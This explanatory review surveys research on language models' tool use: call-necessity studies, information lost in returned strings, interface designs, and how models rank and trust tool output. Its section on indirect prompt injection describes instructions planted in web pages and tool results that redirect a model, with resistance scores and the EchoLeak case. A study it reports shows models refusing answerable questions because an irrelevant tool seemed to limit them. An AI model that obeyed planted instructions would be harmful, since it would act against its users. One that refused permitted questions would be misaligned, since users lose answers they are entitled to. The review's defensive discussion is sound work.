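Cheng and colleagues counted a tool as necessary if a model failed at least one of ten unaided attempts at a question. They then gave the model a calculator for arithmetic or a search engine for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The table shows unnecessary calls, where the model called a tool it didn't need, and missed calls, where it needed a tool but didn't call it. All figures are shares of all questions.

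| Model | Arithmetic: unnecessary | Arithmetic: missed | TruthfulQA: unnecessary | TruthfulQA: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often and the search engine too rarely, while the smaller Qwen3-4B did the reverse. Telling either model to make fewer calls would therefore help it on one kind of question and hurt it on the other.

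The definition of need is strict, because a question counts as requiring a tool unless the model answers it correctly ten times in a row. A model that is right 98% of the time has only an 82% chance of doing so (0.98¹⁰), so about 18% of such questions would count as requiring a tool. With a penalty of 0.03 per call, calling the tool would not be worthwhile on any of them, since it could raise accuracy by at most 0.02. A missed call on TruthfulQA may not have mattered either, because many of the misconceptions its questions test also appear on the web.

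### Irrelevant tools and the causes of overuse

Zeng and colleagues found that models were similarly unselective when they could run Python code on GSM8K problems. They called a problem simple if a model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without the tool, and complex otherwise. Six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per complex one. With the tool available, their accuracy rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on complex problems but fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple ones.

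Both changes are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers seem to have used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to measure unaided accuracy. A problem that a model solved by luck would be classed as simple, and the model would tend to do worse on it the next time, with or without a tool. But luck can't explain the largest drop, in which Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 39.4% on problems it could mostly solve unaided.

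Models also call tools that have nothing to do with the question. In a standard test where none of the available tools fits the request, leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time, and open models 62.5% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes of overuse. The first is that models misjudge which questions they can answer without tools. They estimated each model's accuracy without tools by having it attempt every question 1,024 times. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time. It often made none on questions it got right less than 20% of the time, apparently because it had reached a wrong answer and treated it as correct.

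The second cause is rewarding only correct answers, which sets c to zero. A call is then justified even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only one in ten thousand. This explains wasteful calls but not harmful ones, since a model should still avoid calls that lower its accuracy. A model that makes harmful calls must also underrate its own answer or overrate the tool.

### Predicting need from a model's internal state

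Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a different account of the first cause in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They found that before a model starts to answer, it already contains information about whether it needs a tool.

The When2Tool test has 2,700 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Some require calculations of varying size, others require factual knowledge, and the rest require following many steps without a mistake. In a factual task, a model may have to find the capital of France or the "coolant class" of an invented organisation called Taskforce Nimbus-73. Without tools, six models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones. When given tools, they called them even on easy tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

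When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a vector. The researchers joined the vectors for the last token of the prompt into one long vector h and trained a predictor of the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the task requires a tool. The predictor is linear because it only multiplies each number in h by a weight from w and adds up the results, plus a constant b. To get training labels, the researchers had the model attempt 900 tasks without tools and marked those it failed as requiring one.

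On new tasks, the predictor's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher p to a randomly chosen task that requires a tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues found a possible reason why this information doesn't lead to better decisions. They trained one linear predictor for whether a model needed a tool and another for whether it would call one. In the last layers, where the model settles on its next token, the two predictors' weights pointed in almost perpendicular directions. A change in the internal state that indicates greater need therefore has little effect on whether the model calls a tool.

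We still can't safely conclude that models "know" when they need tools. A predictor might rely on clues in the question, such as very long numbers or made-up names, without the model judging its own abilities. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues' predictor worked less well on TruthfulQA, where a question's wording gives little hint of its difficulty.

### When an unneeded tool stops a model from answering

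The rule for calling assumes that a tool does nothing until the model calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, found that this assumption can fail. They wrote 500 questions that models could answer from memory and offered a tool from the same subject area that couldn't help. For example, they offered a currency converter with a question asking for the euro's currency code. On average, six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% when it was available.

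| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Questions on which it called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite lost three quarters of its correct answers while hardly ever calling the tool. In one example, it correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could discuss. A test that counted only irrelevant calls would have given it a very good score. Llama's failures were more closely tied to its many unnecessary calls.

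A successful tool call earlier in the same conversation didn't reliably help. Of the 1,056 correct answers that disappeared when the tool became available, 410 came back after such a call, but 232 other correct answers disappeared.

The effect isn't inevitable, since GPT-OSS and Grok were almost immune. The six models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But the study shows that developers should retest a model's ordinary answers after adding a tool.

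### Which remedies work on hard questions?

Reducing calls is easy, but it can lower accuracy on the questions that most require a tool.

#### Prompts

Paturi and colleagues tried a short instruction explaining that tools are optional, don't limit what the model may answer, and are only for questions that specifically require them. When an unneeded tool was available, the instruction raised accuracy from 23.4% to 64.4% for Flash-Lite, from 38.0% to 83.6% for Llama, and from 65.6% to 93.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

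The instruction had mixed effects on questions that did require the tool. GPT-OSS's rate of calling the tool on these questions fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Flash-Lite and Llama improved on these questions too, so the instruction is worth using with models whose accuracy the tool had lowered, but not with a model like GPT-OSS.

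On When2Tool, Sun, Liu and colleagues compared their predictor with several prompts that simply discourage calls, and the prompts did worse. The figures below show the average change from a neutral prompt across six models, on the 2,250 test tasks that don't require a chain of calls.

| Method | Calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks (points) | Accuracy, hard tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
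| "Use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 | −11.1 |
| "Use sparingly", with reasoning first | −1.00 | −19.7 | −29.3 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.71 | −28.7 | −41.4 |
| Predictor | −0.48 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

The mildest prompt had almost no effect, and the stronger ones removed necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. Having the model reason about whether it needed a tool gave poor results on average, mainly because of the two Llama models, which wrote that they would call a tool but didn't produce a valid call. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

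Asking a model for a plain yes or no on whether it needs a tool isn't reliable either. When Cheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B this about TruthfulQA questions, it said "no" for every one, although it needed help with more than a quarter of them.

#### Predictors

Sun, Liu and colleagues use their predictor to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, and the model writes the rest. The first sentence is a statement that the model can solve the task directly if p is below a threshold, and that it needs a tool otherwise. Raising the threshold reduces the number of calls. The decoding setting in Toolformer also changed how often the model called a tool, but the predictor is better at removing unnecessary calls. It cut calls by 38% overall and lowered performance on hard tasks by only 0.8 points. It runs in less than a millisecond because the model computes the internal state anyway.

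Results differed widely between models, which the average does not show. Llama 3.1 8B often did not follow the opening sentence, and its accuracy fell to 69.7% with 2,381 calls. With the "use sparingly" prompt, it reached 81.4% with 2,868 calls, which is better for most purposes. On hard tasks, Qwen3-32B lost more accuracy per avoided call with the predictor than with that prompt, though the predictor avoided far more calls in total.

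Wu and colleagues used a similar predictor to allocate a limited number of calls. With calls allowed on 40% of the multiplication problems, Qwen3-30B scored 82% using the predictor, compared with 66% when it made calls as the problems came up. The second method is a weak comparison because it uses all its calls on whichever problems come first. Many models exceeded the limit even when the prompt included the number of calls left.

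Predicting when a model needs a tool can also lead to calls that make its answers worse. Mistral does worse on GSM-Hard with a calculator, so when the predictor made it call the calculator more often, its score fell from 51% to 43%. Predicting whether a call will help would avoid this, but when Wu and colleagues tried it, the gains were small and inconsistent, because the model's internal state contains little information about what a tool will return.

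Cheng and colleagues used their predictor to force or block calls. For Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong decisions about whether to call a tool fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. They measured whether the calls matched the need but didn't report whether the answers improved.

All of these methods require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that offer models over the internet don't usually provide. They also require a set of tasks with known answers for training. Sun, Liu and colleagues' predictor still worked on kinds of task it wasn't trained on, as long as they belonged to the same broad category as the training tasks.

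#### Training

Training can change whether a model calls a tool. Besides using the efficiency reward, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, training them to prefer solutions with few calls to those with many. This reduced calls by 82.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model and by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B, and slightly raised their overall accuracy.

The results on harder problems are less clear. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME competition but rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 one. Each has only 30 problems, so the score fell by about three problems in the first and rose by about two in the second. The efficiency reward also had a mixed effect. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 problems from 40.0% to 35.8%, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained about two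 points.

Simpler training may not reduce tool calls. Sun, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 900 examples and then on 6,000, and calls did not drop consistently in either case.

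## What does a returned string fail to tell the model?

When a calculator returns `0.29`, the model receives only those four characters. It doesn't receive the longer number that the calculator rounded, or how many decimal places the calculator keeps. Translators and retrieval systems leave out other information, such as the second-best translation of a phrase or the year a passage was written. The model can sometimes use the question or general knowledge to work out what is missing, but otherwise it has to guess.

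### Precision, units and confidence

Toolformer's calculator returned 0.29 for 400 divided by 1,400, and 0.29 times 1,400 is 406 instead of 400. A number rounded to d decimal places can differ from the true value by up to 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ. Multiplying the number by k multiplies that error too, so the product can be off by up to

k × 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ.

With k = 1,400 and d = 2, this comes to 7, so a model that sees 0.29 and knows that the calculator rounds can conclude only that the original number was between 399 and 413. The calculator would have returned the same string if the true value had been exactly 0.29, and then 406 would have been correct.

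A model can often avoid this rounding error by putting the whole calculation into one call, because the calculator then rounds only the final result. For example, if the model applies the share 400/1400 to a town of 2,100 people in one call, `400 / 1400 * 2100`, it gets 600. If it uses two calls, it gets 0.29 and then 609.

Numbers may also arrive without their units. The Model Context Protocol specification contains two sample weather tools. One returns text that gives the temperature as "72°F". The other returns 22.5, along with "Partly cloudy" and a humidity of 65. The word "celsius" appears only in that tool's output schema, a formal description of the fields in its results. If the software around the model doesn't put this schema into the context, the temperature could be a mild 22.5 °C or a freezing 22.5 °F (about −5 °C), since the clouds and humidity fit either.

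Another sample tool in the specification lists users. Its text output gives the names and email addresses of Alice and Bob, while a structured version of the same result also includes their IDs. A model that receives only the text can't call a second tool that requires Bob's ID.

A returned string usually leaves out the tool's confidence in its answer. A translator built on a neural network computes a probability for each word it might write next, but normally discards these probabilities when it returns the translation. Suppose it gives "bank" a probability of 0.52 and "bench" 0.46 for the Spanish `banco`. The model receives "bank", just as it would if the probability had been 0.99, and has no sign that the word is worth checking. Similarly, a retrieval system's ranked list shows which passage came first, but not whether it was far better than the second or whether all of them were poor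 matches.

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool attach a priority, such as 0.9, to a piece of content, but this indicates how important the content is, not how likely it is to be correct. A translator could write its confidence into the string, as in "bank (52%)". That would be useful only if translations marked 52% were right about 52% of the time, and a model can't check this from a single result.

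### Dates, sources and empty results

One sample output of LaMDA's retrieval system was "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". Nadal was born on 3 June 1986, so this record was correct only from June 2021 to June 2022, and the string doesn't show when it was stored. His date of birth would have stayed correct, but the model would then have needed today's date to calculate his age.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can optionally attach the time a document last changed, which isn't necessarily when its contents were true. If an editor corrects a comma in a 2023 article today, the article gets today's date. A date in the text can also be ambiguous. The specification's sample error message for a rejected booking includes the current date, 08/08/2025. One day later, the same format would produce 09/08/2025, which some readers take as 9 August and others as 8 September.

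LaMDA's retrieval system returned web snippets with their URLs, but its direct answers, such as the current time or Rafael Nadal's age, came without one, as did the calculator's results. This hardly matters for a sum, which anyone can recompute, but Nadal's age had to come from a source, and the model could neither cite that source nor judge it. The tools' results were also joined into one list without labels to show which tool had produced each string. The model couldn't tell from a string's position, because the first string came from the calculator only if the calculator had returned something.

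Software sometimes has the source of a result but doesn't pass it to the model. McpServer's *MCP Server Data Structures Documentation* describes a tool-building library in which a weather result gives the model the text "Weather in NYC: 72F". A structured copy, with the unit spelled out, is for the user's display and stays out of the model's context. Separate metadata can hold the source and a timestamp. The user could therefore see where the temperature came from, but the model could only guess if asked.

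An empty result is also ambiguous. In LaMDA's toolset, an empty list meant that a tool couldn't parse the string, but a search that found nothing would presumably have returned the same list. The model should rephrase its query in the first case and report that it found nothing in the second. For example, if a user asks whether two medicines interact and the model misspells one of the names in its database query, it could take the empty result to mean that there are no known interactions and give the user dangerous advice.

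Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool that rejects its input can set an error flag and explain why, while a search without matches can return an empty list with the flag set to false. A tool that needs more information before it can run, such as the user's GitHub username, can return a request for it. But the model can rely on these distinctions only if the tool's programmer uses them properly. A database that accepts any string as the name of a medicine will return an empty list for a misspelled name, with no error.

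### A new program behind the same name

If a company replaces a tool's program e with a new program e′ but keeps the name, description and parameters, the model will write the same calls as before, because its input doesn't include the program. Only the result changes, from e(args) to e′(args). The model normally receives just one of the two, so unless the software has put earlier results into its context, it can detect the change only if the new result looks odd on its own.

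Some providers change their products this way as a matter of policy. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 November the company updated `chat-latest`, a name that points to the newest model in ChatGPT. It also says that OpenAI will keep updating the model behind the name. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for developers' finished products. A small company that built a translator on `chat-latest` anyway might find that its translations had become less formal overnight, even though its own code had not changed. A model that called the translator would be one step further from the cause.

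In the Model Context Protocol, a server can announce that it has added or removed a tool, but replacing the program behind an unchanged entry in the tool list triggers no announcement. A tool's definition has fields for its name, title, description, icons, schemas and annotations, but none for a version number. The tool's programmer could still include a version number in every result, which would make it easier to connect a strange answer with an update.

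Freezing the tools wouldn't be a good solution, because some of their outputs need to change. A currency tool should update its exchange rate daily, but it shouldn't switch from dirhams per dollar to dollars per dirham. A model would probably detect that switch, because the two rates differ by a factor of roughly a hundred, but it would be unlikely to detect that the tool had begun to include a 2% fee.

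Results can also depend on what a tool has stored. In another example from the specification, a shop's tool creates a shopping basket and returns the string `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must include whenever it adds an item. The model can't tell from the string what is in the basket or how long the shop will keep it. The specification advises developers to state the time limit in the tool's description, for example 24 hours without activity, and to return an explicit error once the basket expires so the model can create a new one.

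### Strings, schemas and code

Developers can reduce these losses by changing how results reach the model. The three main interfaces are plain strings, typed arguments and results, and code that passes results from tool to tool.

#### Plain strings

LaMDA's way of exchanging text is still in use. A version of LangChainGo, a library for building language-model applications in the programming language Go, came out in August 2026. It includes a package in which every tool has a name, a description and a function that takes one string and returns one string. The tools include a calculator, a Wikipedia search, several web search engines and a program that extracts text from web pages.

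The function can also return an error separately from the string, and that error goes to the surrounding program. But when the calculator can't evaluate an expression, it puts the error message in the result string so that the model can read it and try again. This is sensible for the model, but it means the calculator may return either a number or a sentence, and software that counts failures can't easily tell them apart.

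Plain strings are short and can carry anything. A developer can turn almost any program into a tool by having it read and write text, but the model has to learn each tool's conventions from its description or experience.

#### Typed arguments and results

In most current systems, a model writes a call with named arguments, and a schema specifies the arguments a tool accepts and their types. Developers often call this function calling. The calculator in LangChain, a library for the programming language Elixir, requires one argument, `expression`. If the model writes `{"expression": "100 + 300 - 200"}`, it receives the string `200`, with a separate error flag set to false.

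The schema lets software reject a call with a missing argument. But it requires only that the expression be a string, so "a few hundred, minus some" would pass, and the calculator must still check whether the expression can be evaluated. Stricter types would help more. The Model Context Protocol has a sample addition tool that requires `a` and `b` to be numbers, but such a tool can only add.

A tool in the protocol can also declare a schema for its results. The tool must then follow it, and the software that receives the result should check that it does. This check will catch a missing humidity value or a temperature that arrives as a word, but not a temperature of 25.2 that should have been 22.5, since both are numbers.

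Types add tokens. The argument in the LangChain example takes 33 characters instead of 15 for the bare expression, which hardly matters. The tool descriptions matter more, because they are normally in the context whether or not the model calls a tool. Fifty tools with 150-token descriptions would take up 7,500 tokens before the user asks a question. The specification recommends listing tools in the same order every time, so that software can reuse its earlier processing of the list. This saves computation but does not shorten the list.

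The protocol also recommends that a tool with structured results return a second copy as text, so that older software can read it. If an application puts both copies into the context, the model receives the same results twice.

Adding a tool takes more preparation than with plain strings because someone has to write the schema, but the model still needs no further training. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the application has to rename at least one, for example by adding the server's name as a prefix.

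#### Code between tools

With the first two interfaces, every result enters the context before the model can use it in another call. Alternatively, the model can write a short program that calls several tools and passes results between them, so that only the program's final output enters the context. OpenAI supports a version of this, and Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026) records that it added a guide to "Programmatic Tool Calling" in July 2026.

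Suppose a shopkeeper asks for last month's total sales in dollars, and a tool returns 300 orders in euros at 40 tokens each. With plain strings, the model reads 12,000 tokens and then copies 300 amounts into a calculator call, which might take another 1,500. If the results are typed, field names could increase the tokens it reads to 18,000. With code, the model writes a program of perhaps 150 tokens that fetches the orders, adds up the amounts and converts the total, and it reads back a single number. These figures are invented, but code generally saves the most tokens when intermediate results are long and the answer is short. For a single sum, writing a program is more work than calling the calculator.

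Code also avoids some losses. The program can keep 400/1,400 at full precision and multiply it by 1,400 to get 400 again, as long as no tool rounds its output. The program also doesn't make copying mistakes.

The drawback is that the model can't detect problems in results it never reads. If the shop's tool lists refunds as positive amounts, a model that reads the orders might see the word "refund" and subtract them, but a program that adds up the amounts will count them as sales. The program must also refer to the result's fields by name, so the model needs the result's format before it has seen one. This makes an output schema almost essential for code, though it is a convenience when the model reads the results itself.

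| | Plain strings | Typed arguments and results | Code between tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in tokens | Low for short results, high for long ones | Higher, because of schemas and field names | A program and its final output, plus descriptions of the tools |
| Flexibility | Any text can go in or come out | Only what the schemas allow | Loops, conditions and calculations across several tools |
| Work to add a tool | A program that reads and writes text | Also a schema for its inputs, and ideally for its results | Also exact documentation of the results and a safe place to run programs |
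| Intermediate results | The model reads them all | The model reads them all | The model reads only what the program outputs |

### Other people's words in the context

With any of these interfaces, the returned string doesn't show who wrote it or whether it is information or a request. A language model predicts the next token from the earlier ones, using a formula that has no term for who wrote each of them. If a web page contains a sentence telling its readers to do something, that sentence enters the context in the same form as a request from the user. Someone may put such a sentence there to influence models that read the page, which researchers call indirect prompt injection.

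Chat systems give the model some help by attaching a role to every message. In OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The application assigns the roles, so nothing written in a message can change its role. But the role shows only how a text reached the model. A message with the role "tool" may contain a number from a calculator, a memo from the user's colleague or a comment by a stranger.

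The risk that a returned string contains an instruction depends on the tool. A developer can restrict a calculator's results to numbers so that they can't contain an instruction, though a false number can still mislead the model. LangChainGo's calculator doesn't offer this protection, since its string may also contain an error message. Nobody can restrict a translator in the same way, because a faithful translation includes any instructions in the original. A retrieval system passes on text from everyone who has contributed to its collection, which for web search means anyone who can publish a page.

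Using code to pass text between tools offers some protection here. If a program fetches a web page, has it translated and saves the translation to a file, the text never enters the model's context and can't affect what the model writes next. This doesn't help when the user wants a summary, since the model has to read the page.

A model can't simply ignore every instruction in a tool output. An instruction in an error message to choose a future departure date is useful only if the model follows it. Similarly, programmers often keep a file of instructions in a project's folder, and OpenAI expects a coding assistant to follow them when a user asks it to add a feature.

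### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank tool outputs

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. In the October 2025 version, fixed root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that the context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text, attached files and the model's own earlier messages come below all of these and have no authority.

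An instruction in a tool output counts only as information if it has no authority. The model may tell the user that a web page contains an instruction, but it shouldn't follow the instruction just because it is there. However, someone higher in the ranking can give a text authority and limit how much it has. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells a shop's assistant to adapt its style to a customer's written preferences but to ignore anything in them that affects the substance of its behaviour. The preferences include a closing thank-you phrase and a demand for any shipping discount the customer asks for, so the assistant should use the phrase but refuse the discount.

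Users often give instructions authority without saying so, as with the coding project, and the model has to judge what they want. OpenAI tells it to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask first. In other cases, it should make its best guess and clearly state its assumption in the answer.

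How much the model should trust a returned text also depends on where it came from. An instruction file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray file in the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model how trustworthy each tool is and how much the user knows about its output. The model can seldom learn these facts from the returned string.

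OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), its updated chain of command explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category from harmful instructions by users or developers.

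The revised Model Spec has a new section on context, including tool outputs. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model shouldn't use information merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, has been misunderstood or would reach the wrong audience. Preferences the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. In one example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should ask the user before paying one with changed bank details. The invoice alone can't show whether the supplier or an impostor provided the new account number.

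OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models must use judgement when their instructions don't cover a case. Anthropic puts even more weight on judgement in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it writes that it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the relevant rules itself. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action.

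The constitution still distinguishes between parties. Anthropic's introduction to it lists Claude's "principals" as Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Tools are not on the list, which implies that an instruction in a tool output has no authority unless a principal gives it some. The two companies seem to agree on this. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines on topics such as tool integrations, as long as they don't conflict with the constitution.

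These documents describe how models should behave, but actual behaviour can fall short. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI says its models in use don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### How often models obey planted instructions

OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% in tests of resistance to indirect injection, where the hostile text arrives through outside content, and 99.99% in tests of direct injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the scores are the shares of attempts that the model resisted, about one indirect attempt in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attempt in 10,000.

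One likely reason for the gap is that a useful agent must act on much of what its tools return. A model loses nothing by refusing every user who asks it to ignore the developer's rules, but if it rejected every web page that contains an imperative sentence, it couldn't do ordinary tasks such as reading out a recipe.

A failure rate of 2.87% is low for a single attempt but adds up over many. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n planted instructions succeeds is

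1 − 0.9713ⁿ.

This reaches 50% at n = 24 and about 95% at n = 100. Most web pages contain no planted instructions, so an ordinary user may never meet one. But an attacker can publish hundreds of pages, or try the same page on many users. Attempts on the same model are probably not independent, since wording that worked once may well work again. That would make the risk from a persistent attacker higher than the formula suggests.

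The rate also depends on how good the attacks in the test are. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests had become too easy to reveal remaining weaknesses. OpenAI therefore trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models and find such weaknesses before wider release. A high score on an older test is thus weak evidence that a model would resist a new and determined attacker.

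Indirect injection can also harm users who make no mistake. Cross cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed a user's data without the user clicking on anything.

Because models don't resist every attempt, the Model Context Protocol also recommends protections in the surrounding software. A person should always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications should show the user a call's contents before sending it, so that private information doesn't leave unnoticed, and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. They must also distrust a tool's annotations, which describe how it behaves, unless they trust the server that supplies them, because a malicious server could describe its own tool as harmless.

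The specification also requires servers to sanitize their outputs, which means removing dangerous content, and advises applications to validate results before the model reads them. Validation works well for a calculator, because software can easily check that a result is a number. Software can also check that a retrieved passage is text of a reasonable length, but it has no simple test for whether a sentence in the passage is addressed to the model. How much harm a planted instruction can do depends on the model's other tools. If the model can only calculate, translate and search, the likely harm is a bad answer or a search query that reveals something private, but the damage can be much greater if it can also send emails or make payments.

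## Does a model believe a tool that is wrong?

Suppose a model works out that a bill comes to 482 dollars, but the calculator returns 428. The model has to decide which number to give the user. Choosing the calculator's number is usually sensible, because calculators are rarely wrong, but trusting an unreliable tool in the same way would be a mistake.

### When deference is reasonable

Let p be the chance that the model's unaided answer is correct, and r the chance that the tool's output is correct. If their errors are independent, the tool is right and the model wrong with probability r(1 − p), and the reverse happens with probability p(1 − r). Leaving out the cases where both are wrong, the chance that the tool is right when the two disagree is

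r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)].

Suppose a model and a tool give different answers, exactly one of which is right, and their errors are independent. The model is right 90% of the time overall. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the probability that its answer is the right one is 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.009), or about 92%, so the model should accept it. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, and the model should keep its own answer. In general, the model should defer whenever the tool is more accurate than the model.

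The value of p depends on the question as well as the model. Suppose a calculator is right 99% of the time. If a model gets 99.9% of short sums right, it should trust its own answers to them, since the calculator would be right in only about 9% of disagreements. If the model gets only 40% of long products right, the calculator would be right in over 99% of disagreements about them.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in nine models. For every model, the best policy depended on the model's own competence as well as the source's reliability. A simple rule can still work fairly well. When the source was right 80% of the time and nearly right otherwise, accuracy was at most 9.5 percentage points below the best policy's if the model always consulted it, and 18 to 35 points below if the model never did.

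A model that sensibly trusts a 99% reliable calculator will sometimes pass on a wrong number, so doing this is not always a sign of bad judgement. The fault to look for is deferring to an unreliable tool as readily as to a reliable one.

### A broken calculator in 2024

In *Tools Fail*, Sun and colleagues traced errors to the tool's input, the context or the tool itself. They tested the last of these with a calculator that deliberately gave wrong answers. The calculator used earlier for the GSM8K results also had minor bugs, but they were unintentional.

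The researchers generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. The numbers ranged from −20 to 20 in the easiest equations and from −1,000 to 1,000 in the hardest. Five models received each equation with a calculator result already in the prompt, so they didn't have to write the calculator call. To make the result wrong for (2 + 3) × 5 = 25, the researchers might replace a digit (21), add or remove digits to change the magnitude (205), or reverse the sign (−25).

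Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with a model's best unaided result. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 coped well with reversed signs, but the other kinds of error lowered every model's accuracy.

Sun and colleagues then added a disclaimer to the prompt, warning the model that the tool could sometimes be wrong and asking it to verify the output. A second version of the prompt contained this disclaimer and a confidence score, and a third contained a list of things to check, such as the sign and the last digit. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step and every calculator result was wrong.

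| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Disclaimer and confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 35 points, which suggests that the model could do many of the sums but did not question the calculator's answers without a warning. Five worked examples without a disclaimer helped GPT-3.5 even more, raising its accuracy to 87%, but they lowered Command-R's from 29% to 11%. The confidence scores added little, even though the researchers calculated them from the right answers, which a real calculator's developer couldn't do.

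A model that ignored the calculator would have done well on this test. Sun and colleagues therefore mixed the 300 wrong results with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each result. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% of the results correctly, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Warnings made the two smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, reject many correct results, which would make a good calculator less useful.

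Step-by-step reasoning didn't always help with this task. When models reasoned first, they mostly erred by rejecting correct results, because they had miscopied the equation and solved a different one.

#### Which errors models noticed

Whether the models rejected a wrong answer depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. If the correct answer were 1,320, for example, this pattern suggests that models would be more likely to reject 1,287, which differs in three digits but is off by only 33, than 1,920, which differs in one digit but is off by 600. The models were also much worse at spotting errors when the correct answer was above a million.

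Models detected wrong results more easily when they could solve the equation unaided. But the larger models also rejected most of the wrong results on equations they couldn't solve. A rough check can rule out an answer without producing the right one. For instance, the product of 120 and 131 must end in zero, so any result that doesn't is wrong.

### Fourteen models and three tools

The models in *Tools Fail* are now old, and they only had to judge a result they were given. Yang and colleagues let 14 newer models call tools themselves: a web search, a program that ran the model's code, and a second language model that summarised documents. The researchers altered what the tools returned and counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer.

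For web search, the researchers used 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results to support a wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz, the unrelated one was "11", and the third was an invented person, Teslan Fengrave. For summaries, they replaced a true claim with a false one or added a false claim. One altered summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention.

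The test of the code tool used 300 arithmetic problems. Software multiplied or divided every number the program printed by 1 + e/100, where e was the size of the error in percent, and reversed the sign for half the problems. With e = 25, a result of 40 became 50, 32, −50 or −32. Small errors ranged from 1% to 100% and large ones from 101% to 10,000%.

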